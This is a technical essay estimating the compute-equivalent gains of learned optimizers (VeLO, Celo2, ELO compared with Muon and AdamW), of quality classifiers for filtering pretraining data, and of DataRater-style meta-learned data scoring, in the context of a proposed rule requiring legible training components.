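*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium: predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting the properties of molecules (OGBG). It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings, a choice that if anything favoured VeLO.

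VeLO does have one setting, the number of training steps, which the user must enter in advance because the network's updates depend on the fraction of the run that remains. Rezk and colleagues tried two values, the number of steps that would fill the benchmark's time limit and 75 percent of that number. On Criteo, VeLO reached the target training loss in 6,088 seconds with the lower value but missed it with the full count. On OGBG, it reached the target in 13,215 seconds with the full count but converged too early on a poor solution with the lower value. It did not reach the training target on FastMRI or ImageNet within the time limit with either value.

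The choice of step count also affected the time to reach a target loss on held-out data. On this measure, the lower count did better on OGBG, taking 7,238 seconds against 8,779 for the higher one. Many hand-designed schedules also need the length of the run in advance, but an optimizer that needs several attempts to find the right step count loses much of the benefit of having nothing to tune.

In a second comparison, Rezk and colleagues fixed the number of steps and measured the training loss at the end:

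| Task | VeLO | Best hand-designed optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1229 | 0.1220 (NAdamW) |
| FastMRI | 0.2804 | 0.2692 (NAdam) |
| ImageNet | 0.1046 | 0.0470 (Adam and NAdamW) |
| OGBG | 0.0153 | 0.0165 (Adam) |

VeLO had the lowest training loss only on OGBG, and on ImageNet its training loss was more than twice the best. On held-out ImageNet images, however, VeLO had the lowest loss, below 1.6, compared with 1.63 for NAdamW and 1.94 for Adam. Its competitors' very low training losses partly reflected overfitting. On Criteo and FastMRI, VeLO's held-out loss was within 0.0003 of the best.

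VeLO looks like a respectable optimizer on these tasks but shows no sign of a fourfold advantage, though there are only four tasks and none involves a language model. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the original tests were too similar to VeLO's meta-training tasks and that those on the MLCommons benchmark included too few competing optimizers. Moudgil and colleagues also report that VeLO failed to carry over to language models above 600 million parameters.

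Meta-training on this scale is worthwhile only if the gain is real and lasting. Even with a gain of 1.25, VeLO would have to train dozens of models the size of GPT-3 to save as much compute as its meta-training used, and with a gain of 1 it would save none.

### Celo2 learns less and travels further

Later designs needed far less compute for meta-training. µLO (2024) combined learned optimizers with µP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings to its width, so that an optimizer meta-trained on narrow models would also work on wider ones. Celo (2025) needed only 24 GPU-hours of meta-training, but it still learned its own schedule, and Moudgil and colleagues blame this for its failure on large tasks.

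With their successor, Celo2, the user sets the schedule and tunes the learning rate as with AdamW, so the network outputs only an update direction. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, using four image datasets shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and runs of 100 to 2,000 steps.

The most distinctive change is to normalize the network's output by dividing the proposed changes to all the weights in a matrix by their typical size. This prevents steps that are far too large on an unfamiliar model, and the user's learning rate alone determines how far the weights move. Moudgil and colleagues tested this on a language model with 30 million parameters. Normalization lowered the final loss from 3.961 to 3.812, but applying it to a network that had learned without it raised the loss slightly, to 3.992.

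During meta-training, the program multiplies a model's initial weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, which forces the optimizer to cope with very different scales. Leaving this out mattered more, raising the loss to 4.417. Eight units per layer in the optimizer's network gave a lower loss than 4, 16 or 32. If the advantage of learned optimizers came from complicated rules that no formula could express, one might expect more units to help, at least with enough meta-training.

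The team then used Celo2 to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models used for meta-training. Training remained stable, and Celo2 outperformed AdamW and VeLO. This is striking transfer for a rule learned from thumbnail images, though the researchers had made some design choices by comparing losses on the small language model.

The lead over AdamW is harder to interpret. Moudgil and colleagues took AdamW's range of learning rates from earlier work that had spent more compute on tuning, and also varied its weight decay, so they did not neglect the baseline. But they set the decay of AdamW's squared-gradient average to 0.999, although they describe 0.95 as the standard choice for recent language models. Using 0.95 for the corresponding average in Celo2 lowered the loss on the small model from 3.893 to 3.812, and AdamW might have benefited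 from the same change. The 1.3-billion-parameter run also used only ten tokens per parameter, half the Chinchilla ratio, and did not include Muon.

### How much of the gain is Muon's

Celo2 contains a large hand-designed part, the orthogonalization step from Muon. A matrix of proposed changes is a combination of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. A few strong directions usually dominate. Orthogonalization makes all the strengths roughly equal, so the weaker directions also contribute.

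Computing the strengths exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a method called a Newton–Schulz iteration. The program divides the matrix $X$ by its overall size and then applies the following update five times:

$$X \leftarrow aX + \left(b\,XX^{\top} + c\,(XX^{\top})^2\right)X$$

In Celo2's code, $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$. Each application keeps the directions the same and changes a strength $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. Over five applications, a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and finally 0.70. Strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 end at 0.71 and 0.77, so directions whose strengths differed by a factor of 50 end up with nearly the same influence.

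Muon applies this procedure to a running average of the gradient. Celo2 applies it to the network's output and uses Adam for the remaining parameters, such as the token embeddings. To measure the effect of each component, Moudgil and colleagues started with a version that used the network for everything. Adding orthogonalization lowered the loss on the 124-million-parameter model even when the network had been meta-trained without it, and lowered the loss further when meta-training included it. Using Adam for the remaining parameters also helped, so both readable components improved on the fully learned optimizer.

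To isolate what the network adds, the team compared Celo2 directly with Muon. They used the Kimi developers' version of Muon, which multiplies the orthogonalized update by 0.2 to match the typical size of Adam's updates. With the same multiplier in Celo2, the update rules differ only in that Muon orthogonalizes a running average and Celo2 orthogonalizes the network's output. The final loss on the 124-million-parameter model was 3.35636 with Muon and 3.35588 with Celo2.

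The 0.014 percent difference in loss corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.003, using the exponent of 0.05 that Qiu and colleagues cite. They put the variation between identical runs at about 0.1 percent of the loss, which is seven times as large. Without the multiplier, Celo2's loss was 3.36785, and Muon would have reached that loss with about 7 percent less compute. The multiplier, a hand-picked constant, therefore made about 25 times as much difference as the network did. The comparison also fixed weight decay at 0.1 for every optimizer, so better tuning could reverse the difference between them.

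Moudgil and colleagues found that orthogonalization made training take 1.3 times as long, well above the 10 percent overhead that Wen and colleagues expect from a good implementation. Muon has the same overhead, so this doesn't affect the comparison between the two.

### Longer runs, with Muon as the teacher

A learned optimizer trained on runs of at most 2,000 steps may go wrong in longer ones. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that the usual procedure wastes compute because every training run starts from a fresh model. The optimizer soon learns to handle the early steps, but training keeps repeating them and includes few of the later steps, where errors have built up. Their method, ELO, resumes some runs from a point where progress had stalled.

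To find such points, the program keeps a difficulty score. If $\ell_n$ is the loss at step $n$, the score is

$$V_n = \max\big(0,\; V_{n-1} - (\ell_{n-1} - \ell_n)\big)$$

The score stays at zero while the loss falls, and it increases when the loss rises. For losses of 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1, it would be 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The program finds the step with the highest score and saves the model from 50 steps earlier. Four out of five new practice runs start from a saved model. When nine out of ten did, some runs reached step 91,221.

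On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because an untrained optimizer accumulates huge errors over thousands of steps. ELO therefore starts by training the network to imitate a hand-designed optimizer. The hand-designed optimizer makes the updates, and the network learns to match their direction and, with less emphasis, their size. The network then gradually takes over the updates, and by the end it learns only from the loss. Huang and colleagues tried several hand-designed optimizers as the teacher and found that Muon worked best for Celo2, while AdamW worked best for a simpler network without orthogonalization.

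The team trained a language model with 124 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens and one with 350 million parameters on 7 billion. Celo2 with ELO did slightly better than Muon at the smaller size. At the larger size, it did about as well as Muon and clearly better than AdamW. The team tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimizer, which makes this a better comparison than the one in the Celo2 paper. Meta-training still took less than seven hours on one GPU.

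Like AdamW, the simpler network treats each weight separately, so comparing the two is another way to judge what learning adds. With ELO, the network slightly outperformed AdamW on the 124-million-parameter model. In both cases, the network did a little better than a formula of the same kind. The gap between methods with and without orthogonalization was larger. Each network began by imitating the formula it was later compared with, so meta-training may have recovered that formula and refined it slightly.

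Results on image classification were mixed. Celo2 with ELO trained a vision transformer to 76.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.2 percent for AdamW. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, it led by only 0.4 points, and Celo2 without ELO fell 1.8 points behind AdamW. Huang and colleagues did not report results for Muon on these tasks, so orthogonalization could account for some of the lead.

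### Optimizers in large models

Large developers have so far described using hand-designed optimizer formulas, such as Muon for DeepSeek-V4 and AdamC for Reflection's Beam model. AdamC corrects how weight decay changes over the run. In Beam's recipe, weight decay follows the square of the learning-rate schedule and falls to zero by the end. The peak learning rate, $7.63701912 \times 10^{-4}$, came from an equation that Reflection fitted to many small runs. The equation relates the best learning rate to model size, training tokens and batch size. A reviewer can read both the optimizer's formula and the settings found by search.

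Reflection would probably have rejected Celo2 on the published figures, since a gain of 0.3 percent is far below its 5 percent threshold for noise. That could change with meta-training on language models instead of tiny images, as Moudgil and colleagues suggest. Developers could easily try this because meta-training now takes only a few GPU-hours, whereas the compute it required was the main objection to VeLO.

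Learned optimizers currently have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.00 over the best hand-designed optimizer. The exact losses behind this figure come from models with 124 million parameters. The largest comparison with Muon, at 350 million parameters, ended in a tie. That run took about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, and Beam's pretraining took over 200,000 times as much. Celo2 beat AdamW at 1.3 billion parameters, but this does not raise the estimate, because Muon probably also has a gain of 1.2 to 1.4 over AdamW at about that size.

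## Quality classifiers that filter pretraining data

Large developers have so far done without learned optimizers, but many depend on learned filters. Olmo 3, Beam and several public datasets use quality classifiers to choose web pages. Because these filters shape pretraining, the loss from banning them could be large. Its size depends on how much better classifiers work than good hand-written rules, and published studies don't measure that as directly as one would hope.

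### From a few good examples to a score for every page

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The developer picks a small collection of documents that it considers good, such as encyclopedia articles or answers from a chatbot. It then draws the same number of documents at random from the web crawl as negative examples and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier scores every page in the crawl from 0 to 1, estimating how likely the page is to have come from the good collection. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, often about a tenth of the total.

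The negative examples are ordinary pages that nobody has judged to be bad, and some of them are good. The score therefore measures how much more a page resembles the positive examples than the negative ones, which may not be the same as quality.

One popular classifier is fastText, which breaks a document into words and short sequences of words, called n-grams, and ignores where in the document they occur. After training, each n-gram amounts to a single number, positive if it is typical of the good collection and negative if it is typical of the crawl. The score is

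$$s(x) = \sigma\left(b + \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_m}{m}\right)$$

where the document $x$ contains $m$ n-grams, $c_i$ is the number for the $i$-th one, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This linear model is a good deal less opaque than a deep network, because a reviewer could look up which phrases raised a given page's score. But the list of n-grams is far too long to read, and few entries mean much on their own. Whoever writes a legibility rule would have to decide whether being able to look things up is enough.

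FineWeb-Edu, a widely used dataset of educational web pages, came from a different kind of classifier. Its makers had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*). They then trained a 110-million-parameter network to reproduce the ratings, because running the large model on a whole crawl would have taken too much compute. A common cut-off is a score of 3. The classifiers behind Nemotron-CC, a dataset from Nvidia, use the same small network as their base. A reviewer can read the instructions given to the large model but can't see how either network applies them.

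The compute needed to run a filter can mostly be ignored, even for the small network. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a classifier of this kind needs about 6,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, to score 15 trillion tokens. A fastText classifier does the same job in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no AI chip. At the training speed that *DataComp-LM* reports for H100s, 6,000 hours is enough for about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or roughly 1 percent of the pretraining compute for the larger Olmo model.

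### Seven filters and one training recipe

Comparisons between datasets used to be unreliable because each team trained a different model on its own data. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which only the data changes. Participants filter a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl however they like, then train a model with a fixed recipe at one of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The main measure, CORE, averages results on 22 tests of language understanding, knowledge and reasoning, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100.

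The team's baseline was its own reproduction of RefinedWeb, a dataset cleaned with heuristic filters and deduplication. On top of that, it tried seven further filters with models of 1.4 billion parameters and 28.8 billion training tokens:

| Filter added to the heuristic baseline | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| PageRank (keep pages that many others link to) | 26.1 |
| SemDedup (drop pages with similar content) | 27.1 |
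| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| AskLLM (ask a language model whether a page is helpful) | 28.6 |
| Perplexity (keep text that a small model predicts well) | 29.0 |
| Top-k average logits (a variant of the perplexity filter) | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The fastText classifier did best, scoring 2.7 points above the heuristics alone. The classifier that used text embeddings scored slightly below the baseline, so banning it would not have lowered performance. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network produces to represent a text's meaning, and it gave the classifier much richer information than phrase counts would have.

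The choice of positive examples seems to matter more than the type of classifier. Li and colleagues trained fastText classifiers on four different collections of positive examples, kept the top tenth of documents each time, and trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. The model scored 41.0 on CORE when the positive examples were a mixture of instruction data and well-rated answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A mixture like the one used for GPT-3, of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, gave 37.5. Wikipedia alone gave 35.7, and the linked pages alone gave 34.7. The original RefinedWeb, with no quality classifier, scored 36.9, so two of the four classifiers appear to have made the data worse.

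Li and colleagues also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training data. Most people would probably say Wikipedia is better written than a forum thread, but such intuitions are a poor guide to what helps a model. An engineer trying to write better rules by hand would face the same problem. The winning collection consists largely of questions with answers, as do many benchmarks, which may partly explain why it won.

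The score also depended on how much data the classifier kept. It was 41.0 with the top 10 percent, 39.8 with the top 15 percent and 38.7 with the top 20 percent.

Li and colleagues concede that they could not properly study variation between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. But the ranking of datasets seems stable as models grow. Across ten methods, the correlation between scores at 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters was 0.96.

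### Where the 6.6-fold saving comes from

The paper's best-known number is a 6.6-fold difference in training compute, which is much larger than anything in the table. Li and colleagues trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. Its average score on 53 tests was similar to that of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which used 6.6 times as much compute, with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

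This can't be the classifier's compute-equivalent gain, because Llama 3 isn't the same pipeline without the classifier. Its developers also used a quality classifier, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, and most of the other choices in the two pipelines differ.

The 7-billion-parameter model's training included other steps that could each raise benchmark scores independently of the original filter. The team added code and mathematics from two other collections. Near the end of training, it ran two separate cool-downs, periods in which the learning rate falls, on a mixture with 30 percent mathematics and a stricter filter, then averaged the weights of the two resulting models. A last stage of 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model could handle.

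A comparison with Llama 3 8B can also make compute savings look large, because the model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. With that much training, scores rise so slowly that a modest difference in score corresponds to a large multiple of compute. Llama 3 8B was still ahead on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, by 66.2 percent to 63.7. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models were weaker at code and mathematics.

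### What 2.7 points are worth in compute

The controlled comparison at 1.4 billion parameters is a better starting point. The baseline's scores at two scales give a crude curve for converting its benchmark points into compute. Suppose that CORE rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If the baseline scores $S_1$ with compute $C_1$ and $S_2$ with compute $C_2$, then a filter that adds $\Delta$ points has a gain of about

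$$CE \approx \left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)^{\Delta/(S_2 - S_1)}$$

A run at the smaller scale takes $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs and one at the larger scale $5.7 \times 10^{21}$, which is 23.75 times as much. With only heuristic filters, the scores are 27.5 and 36.9, a difference of 9.4 points. For the fastText classifier's 2.7 points, this gives

$$23.75^{\,2.7/9.4} \approx 2.5$$

The two scores come from different datasets, however. The 27.5 belongs to the team's reproduction of RefinedWeb and the 36.9 to the original, which apparently scored only 25.1 at the smaller scale. With the original at both ends, the difference is 11.8 points, and

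$$23.75^{\,2.7/11.8} \approx 2.1$$

The second figure is more consistent, but both are quite uncertain. Two data points aren't enough to tell whether the line is straight. If noise between runs had shifted the 2.7 points by half a point in either direction, the second estimate would range from 1.8 to 2.4. The fastText classifier also scored highest of seven filters on the measure used for the conversion, so some of its lead is probably luck.

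Repeating the calculation at 6.9 billion parameters shows how fragile it is. The best classifier led the original RefinedWeb by 4.1 points, which would be a gain of 3.0 on the steeper of the two lines. But the classifier filtered the reproduction, which had scored 2.4 points higher than the original at the smaller scale. If the reproduction kept that advantage, the heuristics alone would have scored 39.3, the classifier's lead would shrink to 1.7 points, and the gain would be about 1.6. A gain of about 2 is a fair reading of these results, measured against RefinedWeb's rules on the tests that make up CORE.

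### Which abilities improve

The measured benefit of filtering depends heavily on the choice of tests. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from either FineWeb, a large web dataset cleaned with heuristics, or FineWeb-Edu, its classifier-filtered subset. The average score over nine English tests was 42.3 with FineWeb and 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu. Nearly all of that gain came from two tests of school science, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, where scores rose by 10.8 and 9.4 points. Over the other seven tests, the average change was 0.05 points, and five scores fell.

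FineWeb-Edu's classifier greatly improves a model's performance on science questions but barely affects its everyday common sense. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) repeats a claim that 35 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu match 350 billion tokens of raw English text. The results on individual tests make it very unlikely that a tenfold saving applies to language ability in general.

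A better classifier raises scores on a wider range of tests. Wang and colleagues made Ultra-FineWeb by filtering FineWeb with a fastText classifier, whose positive examples they chose by experiment. In each experiment, they trained a nearly finished model of about a billion parameters on a final 10 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from candidate documents, and checked whether its scores improved. This took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The average score with Ultra-FineWeb was 45.9, and this time scores on the seven tests other than ARC rose by an average of 1.5 points.

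Nait Saada and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between measures. They trained models with 350 million parameters on crawl data, filtered with classifiers that used different good collections. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. For most collections, it improved prediction of the good collection's text only up to a point, even though the classifier selects pages that resemble that text. With two of the collections, a strict filter produced a model that predicted the good collection worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The compute-equivalent gain would then be below 1 if measured by loss on that text, but well above 1 if measured by ARC-Easy.

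The explanation follows from what a classifier estimates. Let $p_{\text{HQ}}(x)$ be how common a type of document is in the good collection and $p_{\text{LQ}}(x)$ how common it is in the crawl. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers from both assigns the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\text{HQ}}(x) + p_{\text{LQ}}(x)}$$

If news reports make up 2 percent of the good collection and 1 percent of the crawl, their score is 0.67. Worked physics problems might make up only 0.5 percent of the good collection but 0.01 percent of the crawl, so their score is 0.98. A strict filter would keep the physics and drop the news, even though news is four times as common in the good collection. The selected text thus resembles the part of the collection that is least like the web, and that part is closer to the benchmarks. This would also explain why training on filtered crawl pages can work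 better than training on the good collection itself, even when the collection is large enough, a result that Nait Saada and colleagues call striking.

They then tested whether the score measures cleanliness. If it did, a model trained on high-scoring text should outperform a model trained on messy text, even when both are tested on messy text, because clean examples are easier to learn from. This happened with mixtures of clean and deliberately damaged documents, but not with the tiers produced by a quality classifier. Style and subject seem to account for much of the score.

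Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the manner of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 percent of pages moved from rejection to acceptance at the cut-off of 3. For the two Nemotron-CC classifiers, the shares that moved to acceptance were 5 and 7 percent. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz present this as a vulnerability that someone could exploit to slip material into training data. Part of the effect may be legitimate, since a well-organized page could be better training text than a jumbled one with the same facts, and other developers deliberately rewrite pages in this style.

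The large model that supplied the training labels has the same problem. On 100 pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting, human raters using the same criteria gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Those pages were extreme cases, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

In experiments by Turki and colleagues, classifiers trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French web pages almost as a French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the French pages these classifiers selected had higher average accuracy than one trained on the French classifier's selection. The classifiers clearly aren't detecting French vocabulary, but Turki and colleagues can't tell whether they detect something like coherent argument or merely formatting common to the positive examples in every language. A legibility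 rule is meant to prevent this situation, in which developers have built and tested a component that works but don't know what it selects for.

### Beam's classifiers, measured by loss

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of a model's loss on broad text, which is the more general measure. Reflection compared classifiers by that loss for Beam. It first tested the fastText classifier from DataComp-LM and the FineWeb-Edu classifier on a small set of pages that people had sorted into good and bad. They had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.52, respectively. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a good page above a bad one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

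The team therefore trained its own classifier. It prompted a strong language model to judge and label several hundred thousand documents, then trained a small classifier on the labels. The new classifier had an AUC of 0.91 on the same pages, compared with 0.75 for a fastText model trained on the same labels. Agreement with judges can be misleading, as the experience with Wikipedia showed, so Reflection treated these scores as supporting evidence and used the scaling ladder as the main test. It used each classifier to sort the same English web text into quality tiers, applied the same repetition rule to the tiers, and trained models at several sizes.

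The in-house classifier had an average compute efficiency of 1.35 over the ladder, relative to DataComp-LM's fastText classifier, on general web text. This is the best evidence so far that the ranking itself matters, because nothing else varied between the runs. As expected, loss on code and technical text barely differed between the classifiers, since only the English web data had changed.

However, the comparison had no run without a classifier, which leaves a gap in the calculation of a legibility tax. Multiplying 1.35 by the factor of about 2 that fastText seemed to achieve over heuristics would not fill it, because the 1.35 comes from loss on web text and the 2 from question-answering tests. Given what Nait Saada and colleagues found, the fastText classifier may do little for loss on general web text, or even harm it. In that case, Beam's gain over no classifier could be smaller than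 1.35.

Beam's pipeline also uses classifiers to decide which filtering rules apply to a page. Many developers clean web data by applying the heuristics from MassiveWeb, an older dataset, to every kind of page. Reflection instead used three small classifiers to pick out mathematics, code and other technical subjects, then gave each domain its own rules. To see what this had preserved, it applied the standard MassiveWeb rules to the technical web pages in its final mixture. They would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in each domain, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13 percent of the unique tokens in the mixture.

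A rule written for ordinary prose, such as a limit on the share of symbols, will reject a page of equations. The loss of these pages is only partly due to requiring readable rules, because readable rules with different thresholds could keep them if something first identified them as mathematics. Counting formula markup or lines of code might identify many of them, although nobody seems to have measured how many. Reflection also didn't train a model without the 1.8 trillion tokens, so their loss can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of compute.

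### When the good documents run out

Every very large training run, such as one on more than 20 trillion tokens, has little spare text, so strict filtering can force the developer to repeat documents. Most of these experiments avoid this problem. Nait Saada and colleagues wanted to study quality on its own, so they never filtered strictly enough to repeat a document. The smaller DataComp-LM runs also had plenty of text to choose from, since they trained on 28.8 billion tokens from a pool of more than a trillion.

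Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues argue in *GneissWeb* (2025) that filters discarding about 90 percent of the data leave too little for long training runs. FineWeb-Edu keeps only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Beam was trained on 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text, which would have taken more than six passes through FineWeb-Edu if that had been the only source. Data runs out sooner in languages with less web text. Turki and colleagues had enough French, Spanish and Chinese text to use each token at most twice, but when they kept a tenth of the Arabic pages, they had to use each one ten times.

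A model learns less from each repetition of a page, so a mediocre new page eventually helps more than another pass over a good one. Reflection located that point at several model sizes by dividing its English web text into twenty tiers with equal numbers of tokens, keeping only the top few, and repeating them as often as necessary to fill the run. On the ladder, which reproduces the final run's repetition at every size, keeping three tiers worked best at the smallest size and keeping six worked best at the largest.

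The final run was much longer than any of these, so the team kept nine tiers, or 45 percent of the tokens. Each document therefore appears about 1.5 times on average, compared with 4.5 times if the team had kept only three tiers.

A filter that keeps 45 percent of the text can't raise average quality as much as one that keeps 10 percent, so the factor of about 2 from DataComp-LM probably overstates the gain in a run like Beam's. But the classifier also helps decide how often to repeat the documents that pass the filter. Reflection trained on documents in the best tiers about twice and on those in lower tiers less often, which improved compute efficiency by roughly 10 percent over repeating all nine tiers equally. A graded schedule like this needs a ranking, which many heuristics don't provide because they only accept or reject a page.

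The benefit doesn't seem to shrink as models grow, though Muon's may. Emami Gohari and colleagues compared FineWeb with GneissWeb, their filtered version, which keeps about two thirds of the tokens. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens and averaged the results over three samples of the data. GneissWeb led by 2.1 points at 1.4 billion parameters, 2.5 at 3 billion and 2.7 at 7 billion. Its recipe combines classifiers with readable rules and further deduplication, so the lead isn't due to the classifiers alone. The effect of longer training is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu beat FineWeb on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, after 8 billion tokens of training, but that FineWeb was ahead on that test and several others after 380 billion.

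Filtering still helped on a broader set of tests in runs of similar length. Emami Gohari and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, and measured scores of 56.3 for FineWeb, 58.4 for FineWeb-Edu and 61.4 for DataComp-LM's filtered dataset. The standard deviations were 0.1 points, so chance can't explain the differences. But none of these runs needed to repeat data.

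### Better rules as the alternative

A developer who had to give up classifiers would not be stuck with RefinedWeb's rules. The readable baseline has had much less attention than the classifiers, and GneissWeb suggests that there is room for improvement. One of its filters is a readability formula, McAlpine-EFLAW, intended to show how hard a text is for people who speak English as a foreign language:

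$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{words} + \text{words of three letters or fewer}}{\text{sentences}}$$

A page with a very high readability score is usually faulty, for example a list of product names with no full stops. Another filter drops pages with an unusually high or low number of tokens per character, which tends to indicate garbled text. Emami Gohari and colleagues tested each filter alone by training models with 1.4 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens. The average score was 51.9 for FineWeb, 53.2 with the readability filter and 52.8 with the tokens-per-character filter.

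For comparison, training on ten times as much unfiltered text took the baseline to 56.0, apparently on the same tests. By the same crude conversion as before, the readability formula would have a gain of

$$10^{\,1.26/4.05} \approx 2.0$$

This is about what the fastText classifier achieved over RefinedWeb, but it is too little evidence to conclude that a one-line formula can replace a classifier. The scores probably rise faster at the start of training than a straight line suggests, which inflates the result, and the team had tuned the thresholds on these tests. The same objections apply to the conversion for fastText, so anyone who accepts a factor of 2 for the classifier has little reason to dismiss the formula.

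The two filters aren't entirely readable either, because they rely on four small fastText classifiers to identify pages about science, education, technology and health, which get looser limits. Emami Gohari and colleagues' finished recipe combined both filters with two quality classifiers and, at the same scale, gained 0.9 points over FineWeb on a somewhat different set of tests. It's therefore not clear that the quality classifiers added much to the filters when two thirds of the text had to remain.

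Simple rules also do much of the filtering at Reflection. They removed 32.1 trillion of 47.0 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text, and the quality classifier removed another 8.2 trillion. Reflection found many of these rules through an automated search guided by a language model's ratings, but the rules themselves are readable.

No published study has directly compared the best classifier with the best set of readable rules on a scaling ladder with realistic repetition and broad validation text. Until one does, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2 to 2 seems reasonable for quality classifiers on web text. The gain would be near 2 if the benchmark gains at small scale carry over to long runs, and near 1.2 if better rules and the need to keep more of the data take away most of the advantage.

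## Models that score each example by its effect on training

Quality classifiers score a page by its resemblance to chosen documents. Several research groups have tried to build learned models that instead score a document by how much training on it lowers a language model's loss on held-out text. This is closer to what a developer wants from a filter, but the scores are at least as opaque as a classifier's, so a legibility rule would ban these models too.

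### DataRater and its meta-gradients

The most direct method comes from Google DeepMind. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train two models together, a rating network with 50 million parameters and an "inner" language model with 400 million. The rating network gives each document in a batch a score $s_i$, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

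The inner model then trains on the batch, with each document's gradient $g_i$ multiplied by its weight. With the simplest optimizer and a learning rate of $\eta$, the step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

Next, the program measures the updated model's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ on held-out documents. This loss depends on $\theta'$, which depends on the weights, which in turn depend on the rating network. Backpropagation can therefore follow the chain from the held-out loss back into the rating network. Researchers call the result a meta-gradient. For a single step, it works out as

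$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}}{\partial s_i} = -\eta\, w_i\,(a_i - \bar{a}), \qquad a_i = \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(\theta') \cdot g_i$$

The alignment $a_i$ is large when a step that helps the model predict document $i$ also helps it predict the held-out text. $\bar{a}$ is the weighted average alignment over the batch. Suppose three documents have equal weights and alignments of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3. The average is 0.2, so the update raises the first document's score, raises the second's a quarter as strongly, and lowers the third's.

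Backpropagation through thousands of training steps is too noisy to be useful for learned optimizers. Calian and colleagues avoid this problem by backpropagating through only two steps. They also tried up to eight steps and got very similar results, but even eight are too few to detect a document's benefit if it appears much later. They used eight inner models and restarted them periodically to cover different stages of training.

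The held-out documents came from the same dataset as the training documents, so the goal was to learn that dataset faster, including its junk, rather than to raise benchmark scores.

After meta-training, the rating network filters each large batch by scoring the documents and dropping the lowest-rated ones. If it drops 75 percent, it scores four documents for every one kept. Scoring takes only a forward pass, which uses about a third of the compute of a training step. When the model being trained has 1 billion parameters, the rating network is a twentieth of its size, so the filter adds about $4 \times \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{20}$, or 7 percent, to the training compute.

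### Large savings on raw text, small ones on clean text

Calian and colleagues meta-trained a separate rating network for each of three datasets. The Pile, a collection from many sources, was the least filtered. C4 is web text that its makers cleaned with hand-written rules, such as dropping lines without closing punctuation, and the third dataset was a version of C4 without most of this cleaning. The best results came from discarding 75 percent of the Pile, 50 percent of the less-cleaned C4 and 10 percent of standard C4. The team found these percentages with 50-million-parameter models, and the same percentages worked best for models of up to 1 billion parameters.

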